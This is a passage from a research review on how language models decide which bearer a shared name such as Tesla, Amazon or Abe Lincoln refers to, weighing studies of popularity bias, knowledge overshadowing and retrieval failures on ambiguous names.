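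For Tesla, by contrast, five of the six models answered about the inventor, Nikola Tesla, whose article had 37 million views, compared with 23 million for the carmaker's.

A date of birth is an imperfect clue, because people speak loosely of a company's birth, and a model that gives a founding date may be answering in that sense. A question about Amazon's gender avoids this problem. The company's article had 38.7 million views and the mythical Amazons had 5.1 million, and only one model in six answered about the myth. Mixtral replied that Amazon.com is a company and therefore has no gender, so it still answered about the company even though its reply pointed out the mismatch. This fits the definition of the bias well, because the model chooses the more popular bearer even though the clue is strong and it has information about the other one.

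### How much of the gap comes from the questions

The other property questions are less convincing, because many of them fit both readings. "Provide the speed for Jaguar" is the worst case, since a Jaguar car also has a speed and somebody asking about the animal would more naturally write "a jaguar". None of the six models gave the animal's speed, although all six had treated Jaguar as an animal in the grouping task and the animal's article has more views than the carmaker's. Still, answering about the car isn't clearly a mistake. The colour question for Apple has a similar problem. Llama 3 answered it with silver and grey, which are associated with the company's products.

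A founding year, by contrast, fits companies and hardly anything else on the list. In the results for individual names, the models without hints chose the right reading for about 94% of the founding-year questions and about 67% of the others. This 27-point difference is more than twice the gap between preferred and alternative readings.

The expected pattern is reversed for the animals and fruits. The models preferred the animal and fruit readings, but they were right about only 64% of the speeds and 81% of the colours. They were right about every founding year, which required the company reading they supposedly neglected. For Dove, all six models gave the company's founding year, even though the bird's article had over a thousand times as many views as the page chosen for the company. That page's view count looks too low for such a familiar brand.

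So the results depended on the strength of the clues as well as on the models' preferences. A better design would use equally strong clues for both bearers, and each clue would fit only one of them, as in the AmbER sets.

The preferred readings are also rough, for two reasons. First, Sedova and colleagues assigned them to whole groups of names rather than to each name. Since the models treated the list of people as companies, "company" became the preferred reading for Tesla, and an answer about Nikola Tesla counted as a success for the alternative reading even though the inventor is the more popular bearer. Second, the other names in a list provide context, so "Penguin", "Fox" and "Lynx" together suggest animals far more strongly than any one of them does alone. The nearly uninformative sentences that Provatorova and colleagues used with entity linkers come closer to showing what a system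 does by default.

Many of the names also have more than two bearers. Wikipedia's disambiguation pages list an average of 80 entries for the names of abstract ideas and 69 for those of mythical figures. Mars, for example, is a god, a maker of chocolate bars and a planet. None of the models gave the god's gender when asked about "Vulcan", although the god's article has four times as many views as the company's. This may be because Vulcans are also aliens in Star Trek.

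The sample is also small. With 49 names, a single name moves a model's score by two points, and the average gap without hints is about 32 answers out of 294. The researchers scored one run of each question at a setting that allows answers to vary, although they report little variation between runs and no significant change with 20 other prompt formats. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places. One lists all six models as recognising Cisco, a town in Texas, when given a hint, but the appendix quotes three that didn't. The figures for single names are therefore approximate.

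None of this affects Amazon's gender or the contrast between "Boeing" and "William E. Boeing". Both are good evidence that a model can have information about a bearer and still fail to choose it when the name is short and shared with a famous company. They don't show how often this happens, because the names were picked by intuition and nearly all are well-known brands.

### Denying their own answers

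In the last part of the experiment, Sedova and colleagues asked each model to confirm, with a yes or no, the facts it had given. They asked five times and counted a single yes as confirmation. No model confirmed everything. Llama 3 did best, confirming 46 of its 49 founding years in full. Results were worst for birth dates, where GPT-3.5 rejected all six it had given and Mistral rejected all ten.

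Some of these denials look like a change of bearer. Llama 3 gave a birth date for Philips, then rejected that date in the next question on the grounds that Philips is a company and not a person, although the question said "a person Philips".

Other rejections have nothing to do with choosing a bearer. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, then gave that same date as the correct one, so it had the right man and the right fact. The prompt probably encouraged this by instructing models to answer "No" if they couldn't answer, and to give a one-word answer before any explanation. The rejection rates are therefore a poor measure of how often a model switches between bearers, but they show that asking a model to confirm its answer was an unreliable check, since many of the answers these models rejected were about the right person.

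### Human names that look like something else

A preference for one type of reading can appear even when a name has only one bearer. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) studied this in software that removes personal information from text, which has to recognise people's names before it can hide them. They assembled about 12,000 real human names that are one letter away from the name of a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. The surname "Adomite", for example, is one letter away from the mineral "adamite". They removed every human name that exactly matched something else.

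Researchers put names into two-sentence texts that could describe either a person or a thing, then asked 12 language models to pick out the personal information. In one text, traces of Adomite are found at a work site, and the next sentence mentions a culprit. GPT-5 found 97% of a control group of popular first names and 72% of the ambiguous names, while GPT-4o found 98% and 69%. Names that resemble minerals were by far the hardest, and GPT-5 found just 12% of them.

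Spelling explains these errors better than fame does, because many mineral names end in "-ite", and "traces of" usually precedes a substance. Few people have heard of adamite, so it is unlikely to have overshadowed the Adomites. Pham and colleagues also found that models did better on names with more Google results when the names resembled those of organisations or bacteria. For mineral-like names, the benefit was slight and reversed for the most common ones.

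People found the texts difficult too. In a survey, 204 volunteers recognised 66% of the ambiguous names as human, compared with 97% of the ordinary ones. The survey concentrated on names that models often get wrong, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the models' scores. A reader who takes "Adomite" for a substance is guessing sensibly from little evidence, and some of the models' errors are similar.

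Results like these go out of date quickly. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 59% of the ambiguous names, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 81%, and the two Gemini 3.0 models that the researchers added after the paper was accepted found 92–93%. All six models in the company-name experiment are from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may well do better on those questions too, but this progress doesn't prove it, because recognizing that a word is somebody's name is a different task from deciding which of two people it refers to.

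### Two people with the same name

In the experiment with company names, models had to choose between Tesla the carmaker and Tesla the inventor, rather than between two people. Almost any clue should separate a company from a person. Two people who share a name both have birthdays and jobs, so telling them apart usually takes more specific clues. The Tesla results therefore provide little evidence about how models choose between the two Abe Lincolns.

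Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, had GPT-4.1-mini guess people's nationalities from their names by first recalling famous people with the same or a similar name and then taking a vote among their nationalities. Accuracy was 81%, compared with 75% when the model guessed directly, so a famous namesake is often a useful guide to where a name comes from. In a few cases, more famous namesakes led the model to a wrong answer. But the model was instructed to think of famous people, so those errors are weak evidence of what it would do unprompted.

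*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asked models to name a computer scientist's field and one real piece of evidence, such as a paper title or a co-author. Models recognised researchers with common East Asian names 22.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for those with uniquely spelled names. A model could fail by describing a namesake, merging several researchers or knowing nothing about any of them, and the scores don't distinguish these cases. Li also filtered out names that several researchers share, because they would have made it harder to measure how much a model knows. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026), a later study of 36 models, specifies the intended person in every question and scores a biography of a namesake zero, the same as a refusal.

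A brief literature search found no experiment that asks models from 2025 or 2026 about a name shared by two people and records which person they describe from memory, though one may exist. The AmbER questions about people could supply much of the material for such an experiment, because they can be asked without the accompanying articles. Researchers would first have to check that a model knows the relevant fact about each less famous person. Many of those people are about as obscure as the trombonist, so the check might rule out a large share of the questions.

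## Is fame the cause, or something that goes with fame?

Abe Lincoln the president differs from Abe Lincoln the trombonist in more than fame. Models store more facts about the president, Wikipedia has more text about him, and words such as "battle" often appear near his name. So when a system does better on famous bearers of a name than on obscure ones, there are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts a different experimental result.

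| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model gives the more frequent bearer too much weight | Errors favour the frequent bearer even when the model can recall the relevant facts about both, and they increase with the difference in frequency |
| The model knows too little about the rare bearer | The gap disappears on facts that the model can recall when given an unambiguous description |
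| More text matches the famous bearer | The gap disappears when both bearers have articles of equal length and equal numbers of documents |
| One strong association links the name to an attribute | Errors depend on the attribute in the question, and sometimes favour the less famous bearer |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Chen and colleagues found that the accuracy gap grew with the gap in page views, which fits all four, because knowledge, article length and associations tend to grow with page views too. Sedova and colleagues checked that models could describe both readings of a name, but this rules out only complete ignorance of one reading. The third explanation applies mainly to search systems, because when a model answers from memory, the amount of text about a bearer is the same thing as that bearer's frequency in training.

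Fame and association also overlap, as a simple product shows:

mentions of a bearer with an attribute = mentions of the bearer × share of those mentions that involve the attribute

Suppose the training text mentions the president a million times and the trombonist 200 times. If 100 of the president's mentions and 180 of the trombonist's involve a musical instrument, a model that relied on those two counts would choose the trombonist, even though the president is mentioned 5,000 times as often overall.

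This product has the same form as Bayes' rule, so it is usually a good guide. It can mislead when a question mentions an attribute only to exclude it. In a question about "the Abe Lincoln who never held political office", the words "political office" suggest the president, but "never held" rules him out.

### Page views and training mentions

Most studies measure fame by Wikipedia page views, but a model's prior comes from its training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* compared page views with mentions in the 7.4 trillion tokens of text that trained two open models, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The researchers took 5,000 Wikidata entities of each of five types, counted how often their names and aliases appeared in the text, and kept the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned of each type, or 2,000 in all.

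They asked each model to rate every entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000. They also asked which of two entities was more popular, and ranked the entities from the answers. The table shows how well each measure agreed with the number of times each entity was mentioned in the training data, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | All entities | Least mentioned | Most mentioned |
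|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Ratings, 7B model | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Ratings, 32B model | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Comparisons, 7B model | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons, 32B model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The larger model's comparisons correlated with training mentions slightly more strongly than page views did. Across all entities, the other three sets of judgments correlated slightly or clearly less strongly than page views did. The researchers conclude that the models' judgments follow training mentions more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity, but these correlations don't establish this, because none of them measures how closely a model's judgments follow page views.

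The correlation of 0.76 also makes page views look more reliable than they are, because the sample included only the top 200 and bottom 200 of 5,000 entities, which nearly any measure can separate. Among the least-mentioned people, page views had no relationship with training mentions (a correlation of 0.003), and many tail entities are about that obscure. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views, mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and links in a database of facts, and found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.35 between them.

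Shared names make mentions harder to count. The OLMo researchers had GPT-4.1 discard any alias that commonly refers to something else, such as "us" for the United States. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removes the ambiguous names that matter here. Without that filter, a search for "Abe Lincoln" would count every mention of either man toward both.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions with an entity linker, DBpedia Spotlight, which avoids combining the counts of entities that share a name. But Spotlight scored only 0.12 in Provatorova and colleagues' test on entities overshadowed by a more famous namesake. If it assigns the trombonist's mentions to the president, the bias that researchers want to explain will distort the mention counts they use to explain it.

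Even a perfect count of mentions might not be enough to predict which facts a model learns. *LMEnt* (2025) labelled training text by entity, including indirect mentions such as "the 47th president" and "he", and found that how often a fact appeared did not fully explain whether a model learned it. Among the more frequent facts, those that models got right had appeared slightly more often in passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer.

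### Popular wrong answers

The main experiments on whether fame is a cause use candidates with different names, such as two rivers or two scientists, so their results apply to shared names only by analogy. They can still show whether a wrong candidate's fame makes a model more likely to choose it over the right answer.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* tested this with 12,210 multiple-choice questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers, which the researchers ranked by page views. They then made several versions of each question, keeping the right answer but changing the wrong ones. One version used three wrong answers chosen at random. In the "popular trap", all three were more popular than the right answer, and in the "reverse control", all three were less popular.

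In the popular trap, the correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen option ranged from −0.76 to −0.95 across the model families. The researchers interpret this as a strong bias towards popular options.

Much of this correlation is built into the design. The right answer in the popular trap is always the least popular option, so a model that chooses it has chosen an unpopular option, and every error is a choice of something more popular. In the extreme case where every right answer is also less popular than the wrong options in all the other questions, a model with accuracy *p* gets a correlation of

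−√(3*p*(1 − *p*))

if no two chosen options are equally popular. A model that ignored fame and guessed at random would be right 25% of the time and score −0.75. A model that was right half the time would score −0.87, whatever the reason for its errors. Ties in popularity can make the figure more extreme still.

Another main result has the same problem. The researchers first asked five models the questions without any options, then gave them the popular trap on the questions they had answered correctly. The models got only 52% of these right. In 99.8% of their errors, they chose an option more popular than the right answer, but this is expected because every wrong option was supposed to be more popular. The models did miss answers they had just recalled, but without results from the other versions of the same questions, we can't tell whether fame was responsible. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.5% on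 questions it had just answered correctly and 33.6% on the full set, so it may have had a more general problem with the multiple-choice format.

Accuracy in the different versions is a better test, because the questions and right answers stay the same. The table gives the percentage of right answers. The figures for the 22 open models are averages over four sets of questions, while those for the two newer models come from one set of 874 questions.

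| Wrong options | 22 open models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| All more popular than the right answer | 43.8 | 58.7 | 55.4 |
| All less popular than the right answer | 43.3 | 67.3 | 64.6 |

The open models did no worse in the popular trap than in the other versions. The researchers attribute about 29% of the errors in the trap to popularity, because the same model got those questions right in the reverse control. These errors amount to 16.4% of all questions, averaged over the four question sets. But the accuracies in the table imply that on about 16.9% of questions, the model was right in the trap and wrong in the control. Changing the options changed many answers, but the changes don't suggest a net pull towards fame.

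These averages could still hide a pull toward famous answers. The researchers point out that a very famous wrong answer can be easy to rule out because it has little to do with the question, which would raise accuracy in the trap. The reverse control is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers used the random version when a question had too few unpopular wrong answers, and most right answers were already obscure.

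The evidence of an effect is better for the newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 6 to 7 points when popular options replaced the random ones, and o1-mini fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. These drops are real but much smaller than the correlations suggest.

The evidence is similarly modest when models answer in their own words. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that roughly 40% to 70% of wrong answers named an entity more popular than the right one. If popularity made no difference, and wrong answers came from the same range of entities as right ones, the figure would be about 50%.

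### When the famous candidate is wrong

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found the opposite of what a simple bias towards fame would predict. They paired scientists with very similar careers, drawn from 9,090 who have Wikipedia pages. For each pair, Gemini wrote a short biography that fitted both people, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. One biography describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was elected a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. A model asked to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein should choose Witten.

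The test has 2,925 questions. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by combining page views, the length of the Wikipedia page and the number of external links on it. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3% of questions. The table shows each model's error rate, in percent, with less and more reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Less reasoning: wrong candidate not more famous | Less reasoning: wrong candidate more famous | More reasoning: wrong candidate not more famous | More reasoning: wrong candidate more famous |
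|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.2 | 17.4 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.3 | 34.7 | 13.2 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 8.2 |

Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. Error rates were also lower when at least one candidate was in the top 1% for fame. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific associations between people and things like awards, institutions and fields, rather than from models simply choosing famous names. These associations can lead a model to overlook the fact that rules a candidate out.

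Ignorance doesn't explain all the errors either. For each pair, the researchers asked two yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and the same question about Witten. Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of the errors were on pairs where it had answered both correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky, since guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. Knowledge clearly did matter, though. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning chose the wrong scientist in 6% of cases when it had both facts right and in 37% when it did not.

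Knowledge may also explain why fame helped. Rejecting Einstein requires knowing that he won the Nobel Prize, and models tend to have more knowledge of famous people. When GPT-5.2 got only one of the two facts right, it chose the wrong scientist 46% of the time if the missing fact was the one that ruled out the wrong scientist, and 32% if it was the one about the right scientist. The difference was in the same direction for all the other model settings. Fame might therefore bias a model toward a wrong candidate while also making that candidate easier to rule out. If the second effect is larger, errors will fall even though the bias is real.

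The best way to tell whether fame itself is the cause would be to look only at cases where the model knew both facts. Hu and colleagues instead looked at cases where the model got exactly one fact right, because its two answers then gave no basis for choosing between the candidates. The models chose the more famous scientist in 45% to 50% of these cases. The right answer was usually the less famous scientist, so this is about the rate one would expect from a model that is right somewhat more often than not and whose choices don't depend on fame. This is fairly good evidence against a strong general preference for famous names.

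The evidence for specific associations is weaker, because Hu and colleagues reached that explanation mainly by elimination. They did not measure how often names and attributes appeared together in the training text, and they say they can't identify frequency as the only cause of the errors.

Their mathematical argument doesn't fill this gap. Its main theorem assumes that the prompt leaves the odds between the two candidates unchanged, so the more frequent association wins. A more general version lets the prompt raise or lower the weight of each association by up to a factor of *B*. The frequent associations are then certain to keep more weight than the correct ones only if their initial advantage is greater than *B*². If *B* is 10, that advantage must be more than 100 to 1.

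Other research suggests that models make errors of association and errors of ignorance about different subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted Llama 3 8B's wrong answers by whether they reflected an association with the subject of the question. For the least popular subjects, 1% of all answers were errors that reflected such an association and 94% were errors that did not. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 14% and 34%. So fame seems to bring more errors of association and far fewer errors of ignorance, and a study that reports only the total error rate can find that fame helps or hurts, depending on the mix of the two types.

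### Fame as a clue

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, separated fame from knowledge more directly. They asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The questions covered ten quantities, including building height and city population. The researchers also asked the models for each entity's value separately. Comparing those values gave the right order more often than the models' direct answers did, so the models often failed to use knowledge that would have given the correct answer.

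In ordinary data, famous rivers are often long ones, so a model that picks the famous river may look as if it knows the lengths. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a balanced set of questions in which four things varied independently:

- whether the larger entity was the more popular one
- whether the question mentioned it first
- whether its name was close to words like "longest" in a standard model of word meaning
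- whether the model's own numbers gave the right order

Models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as accurate when the larger entity was also the more popular one as when it was the less popular one. The effect was small but appeared in models of every size. The order in which the question mentioned the entities had a larger effect, and one small model was almost twice as accurate with one order as with the other.

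This is the clearest evidence here that fame affects answers when knowledge is held constant, although the check on knowledge was coarse. It recorded only whether the model's numbers put the entities in the right order, not how accurate or consistent the numbers were. Lehmann and colleagues describe the effect as an assumption that fame implies size, which is often correct. This isn't quite a preference for famous names, because half of the questions asked for the smaller entity, and on those the same assumption leads the model to choose the less famous one.

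In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and repeatedly tested them during training on questions such as which of two countries is larger. At first the models tended to pick whichever country they had seen more often. They then went through a phase of picking by position in the question, and with enough examples of the task they learned to answer correctly.

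Chan and colleagues also changed the training text. In ordinary text, a few countries get most of the mentions. In the OLMo-2 training data, for instance, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when they also balanced the added examples of the task. This is causal evidence that uneven frequency produces the preference, although selecting different text also changes its topics.

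The same preference appeared in OLMo-2 32B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. At its earliest public checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller quantity, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The model therefore wasn't inferring size from fame. Other strategies replaced this preference as training continued. The small models never lost it completely, and they remained more accurate when the more frequent name was the right answer.

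### An experiment that could decide it

None of these studies uses shared names. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, where they trained models from scratch on artificial sequences with a shared part, a short distinguishing part and a completion. The shared part is like a name, and the distinguishing part is like a clue to which bearer is meant. One kind of completion appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the other.

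The researchers measured how often a model gave the frequent completion when the distinguishing part called for the rare one. They divided this by how often it gave the frequent completion when that was correct. The result, *R*, followed a simple pattern:

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀)

Here *P* is the ratio of the two frequencies, and α and *P*₀ are constants estimated from the results. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore adds the same amount to *R*. Errors also rose when the distinguishing part was short compared with the shared part, which suggests that a model could easily miss a brief clue.

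This shows that an imbalance in training can cause errors when two items share most of their text. But the rare completions had fewer training examples, so the models may have learned them less well. Dividing by success on the frequent completions doesn't correct for that, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of an overweighted prior from the effect of not knowing the rare completions.

A decisive experiment would use one name and two bearers whom the model knows equally well, and vary only how often each appears in training. Researchers could invent several hundred names, each shared by a fictional musician and a fictional soldier, and proceed as follows:

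1. Write passages that state the facts to be tested, such as an instrument or a regiment, equally often for both people and make clear which one each passage is about.
2. Add passages that identify a person only by name and birthplace and contain none of the tested facts. Vary their number so that one bearer has 1, 10 or 100 times as many mentions as the other.
3. Train a second model with the frequencies reversed, so that each person is the head entity for one model and a tail entity for the other.
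4. Ask for each fact using an unambiguous description, and keep only the pairs for which the model recalls the facts about both people equally well.
5. Ask again using the bare name and clues of different strengths.

Because the researchers would know all the frequencies, they could compare the model's choices with those of a perfect reasoner. They could fit this equation to the results:

log(odds of choosing the frequent bearer) = *a* × log(ratio of mentions) + *b* × log(factor by which the clue favours that bearer)

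A perfect reasoner has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Varying the frequencies and the clues separately would show whether a biased model has an inflated prior (*a* above 1) or gives the clue too little weight (*b* below 1). If a gap between the bearers appears only in the pairs excluded at step 4, ignorance is the better explanation. To test for specific associations, the researchers could keep the total mentions equal and vary how often the name appears with one attribute, such as music. The experiment involves no documents, so the results can't be due to a search system having more text to match.

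Making the model's knowledge equal is difficult, because extra mentions of a person might make facts about them easier to recall, even if the passages don't contain those facts, and a simple test of recall could miss the difference. Model size is another concern, because Chan and colleagues' models had only 163 million parameters. Researchers could instead add the invented passages to the training of an existing larger model. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by fine-tuning models of up to 13 billion parameters on artificial facts, and report that the same relationship between frequency and errors held.

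## Do supplied documents, search and step-by-step reasoning correct the choice?

Many chat systems now search the web or a private collection and pass the results to the model, so it doesn't answer from memory alone. This should help with shared names, since an article about the trombonist gives his instrument. But the search may miss the page about the intended entity, leaving the model with its memory and whatever other pages were returned. The search may also return pages about several entities with the same name, and the model may then pick one or merge their facts.

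In the AmbER tests, retrievers often failed at the first point, but Chen and colleagues didn't test the second directly.

### Pages about several bearers

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, tested the second point with questions such as "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" They built the questions from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages:

1. They took names with no more than ten bearers and split the bearers' articles into 100-word passages.
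2. For each name, they looked for two passages about different bearers that had a run of four to nine words in common. This suggests a similar topic, while a longer overlap usually means nearly identical text.
3. A language model wrote a question that the two passages answer differently. GPT-4 wrote the first 1,500, and a smaller model trained on the best of those wrote the rest.
4. Another model looked for further answers in passages about the name's other bearers, and automatic checks removed answers that the passages didn't support.

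The result was 36,098 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. The researchers checked 100 by hand and found problems in about six.

All these questions are underspecified, so a good answer covers every bearer in the documents. Lee and colleagues sorted answers into five categories. For "What is the state where Judge Day was born?", where the documents describe three judges, the categories work like this:

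- A complete answer names all three judges and gives each one's state.
- A partial answer does this for only one or two of them.
- An ambiguous answer gives one state without saying which judge it belongs to.
- A merged answer has "Judge Day" born in Alabama, Rhode Island and Ohio.
- The last category is for models that decline to answer.

The table shows how often each model gave each type of answer, in percent, when it received only passages that contained answers. The bottom row gives the rate of complete answers when the prompt also included two worked examples.

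| Answer | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 26.9 | 32.8 | 12.9 | 7.0 | 38.9 |
| Partial | 32.1 | 41.9 | 33.7 | 47.4 | 25.0 |
| Ambiguous | 15.2 | 4.4 | 22.7 | 18.9 | 12.0 |
| Merged | 21.0 | 18.9 | 23.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| None | 4.7 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Complete, with examples | 20.3 | 43.5 | 21.5 | 10.1 | 58.6 |

These models are from 2023, so the scores are out of date. Even GPT-4 gave a complete answer to fewer than four in ten questions, and every model merged different entities with the same name in about a fifth of its answers. Asked when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate, Llama 2 7B said he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. The earlier dates belong to Felix Grundy and the later ones to Joseph R. Grundy.

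The models could usually find the answer in a passage when it was the only one supplied. In that setting, Lee and colleagues found that the models' answers contained 77% to 86% of the words in the correct answer. When the models were given passages on all the entities that shared the name, the figure fell to between 39% and 63%.

Part of that drop may come from the instructions. The researchers told models to answer from the documents but didn't ask them to cover everyone with the name. GPT-4's rate of complete answers rose by about 20 points after it was shown two examples of the answers they wanted, so some of its earlier omissions probably weren't failures to tell people apart.

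AmbigDocs is evidence that models leave out some bearers of a name, but not that they favour famous ones, because Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the omitted bearers tended to be less popular. They suggest that larger models might favour particular answers because they know more, which could explain why Llama 2 13B did worse than the 7B version. But they didn't test this idea, and GPT-4 did best of all. Anyone with the outputs could check for a popularity bias by comparing the page views of the people named and omitted in partial and ambiguous answers, which made up between 37% and 66% of each model's answers.

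It also leaves out the case that matters most for the bias, where the question has enough detail to identify one entity and the model is given pages about several that share the name. If a model has the articles on both Lincolns and a question about a musical instrument, it only has to match that clue to the right page. This is probably easier than listing everyone with the name, but these results can't confirm it.

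A model could also ask which Judge Day the user means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) suggests that models rarely ask such questions, and do so even less often when supplied with passages.

### Later models and uneven evidence

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) ran three later models on 1,000 AmbigDocs questions in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. They counted a response as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong one. The response didn't have to say which bearer of the name each answer belonged to, so the scores aren't comparable with the rates of complete answers above.

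| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | One document per copy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3% | 54.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 41.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% | 51.5% | 63.0% |

The models did much better with the documents. Without them, they almost never gave every answer, partly because they tended to offer just one and presumably also because they had never learned about some of the entities that share the name.

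The last column shows results for a method designed by Wang and colleagues. Each document goes to a separate copy of the model, so that other documents don't draw attention away from a page about an obscure person. The copies then compare answers over up to three rounds, and a final step combines them. The method raised the scores by 4 to 11.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when one bearer of a name has more documents than another. They took 200 questions with two right answers, supplied one document for the first answer and one, two or three for the second. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3's score fell by up to 8 points as the imbalance grew. They attribute this to the model favouring the answer with more documents and dropping the other.

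If they are right, fame could influence the result even after a successful search, because searches tend to return more pages about famous people. However, the number of documents also rose from two to four in this test, which may account for some of the fall.

Systems can also lose evidence about a possible referent when none of the candidates is famous. Some systems condense long documents before a model reads them. *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with 900 questions about documents whose entities are all invented. Each question mentions an entity in a way that fits two referents. The prompts told the models to keep the evidence for every plausible interpretation. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all of it in 63.8% of cases, Gemma 4 31B in 57.6% and GPT-5.4 mini in 31.9%.

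Each referent had a chain of two to four facts, and missing any one of them counted as a failure, so these figures overstate how often a referent was omitted entirely. Omitting a referent is also weak evidence of popularity bias on its own, because models miss facts about people even when those people are all equally unknown.

### Pages that never arrive

Most of the AmbigDocs tests gave the models the right passages. Each question had nearly three answers, but when a retriever chose five passages per question, it found only 1.2 of the passages with answers on average. GPT-4's answers then contained 41% of the words in the correct answers, down from 63% when it was given the right passages.

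A search can miss a page even when no namesake is competing with it. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) found that neural retrievers consistently fail to find some entities. The researchers mixed each entity's article with 799 unrelated ones and searched for it with the article of something connected to it, such as "Romanesque architecture" for a particular church. Contriever, a widely used retriever, put the right article in its top 50 about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Few people would search for a church that way, so ordinary searches should succeed more often. But the misses weren't purely random, because the researchers could partly predict which entities a retriever would miss from its numerical representation of them.

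Models that write their own search queries can fail even earlier. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models a Wikipedia search tool and asked them questions that take several steps to answer. Half of the 3,600 questions contain a shared name taken from a disambiguation page. For example, "Which films were directed by one of the cast members of City of God?" has different answers for the 2002 Brazilian film and a 2011 film with the same title, and models had to cover both.

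GPT-5, the best of the ten, found 71% of the answers to questions without a shared name and 48% of the answers to questions with one. The answers it reported were nearly always right (93% and 91%). The questions with shared names took slightly fewer steps on average, so extra steps can't explain the gap.

In 71% of GPT-5's failures, the documents it retrieved lacked some of the answers, sometimes because it never looked into one of the entities sharing the name. Only 12% of failures involved a mistake in reasoning about documents it had. When Ji and colleagues had GPT-5 expand and disambiguate the question before answering, the share of answers it found for questions with shared names rose by 13 percentage points. So GPT-5 could think of other entities with the same name, but often didn't until prompted. The researchers didn't report whether the entities it missed were the less popular ones.

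### Rare in different ways

If search helps most with entities that a model can't recall, it should help most with obscure ones. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) tested this with MERLIN, an entity-linking benchmark in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese. Each item pairs a short text containing a marked mention with a picture, and the system must give the title of the matching English Wikipedia article. In one item, the Japanese text mentions only a "cruise ship", but the photograph shows the name *Diamond Princess* on the hull.

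MERLIN therefore tests more than shared names. Its mentions come with a good deal of context, and many of the difficulties involve translation or finding an article's exact title.

Pengpun and colleagues used 15 measures of rarity. Nine came from Wikipedia, such as page views, article length and the number of editors. Six came from Wikidata, such as the number of facts recorded about an entity and the number of languages in which it has a Wikipedia article. For each measure, they took the 5% of entities in the benchmark that scored lowest.

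The resulting lists were quite different, with an average overlap of 37% between two lists (the number of entities on both divided by the number on either). If the lists are the same size, roughly half of the entities on one are also on the other. The article on India's 2016 withdrawal of large banknotes, for instance, had 36,000 page views in 90 days and 980 editors, but the event had only 11 facts in Wikidata.

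Cultural Pangea, the previous best system, was right 81.1% of the time on the whole benchmark, but its accuracy was 15.4 to 39.9 percentage points lower on each of the rare lists. It fell by 37.7 points for the entities with the fewest page views and by 37.0 points for those with the fewest Wikidata facts. A study that used only page views would therefore have missed many of the difficult entities.

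However, none of the 15 measures compares an entity with its namesakes, so these drops may reflect missing knowledge rather than a preference for famous entities.

### Reasoning with and without search

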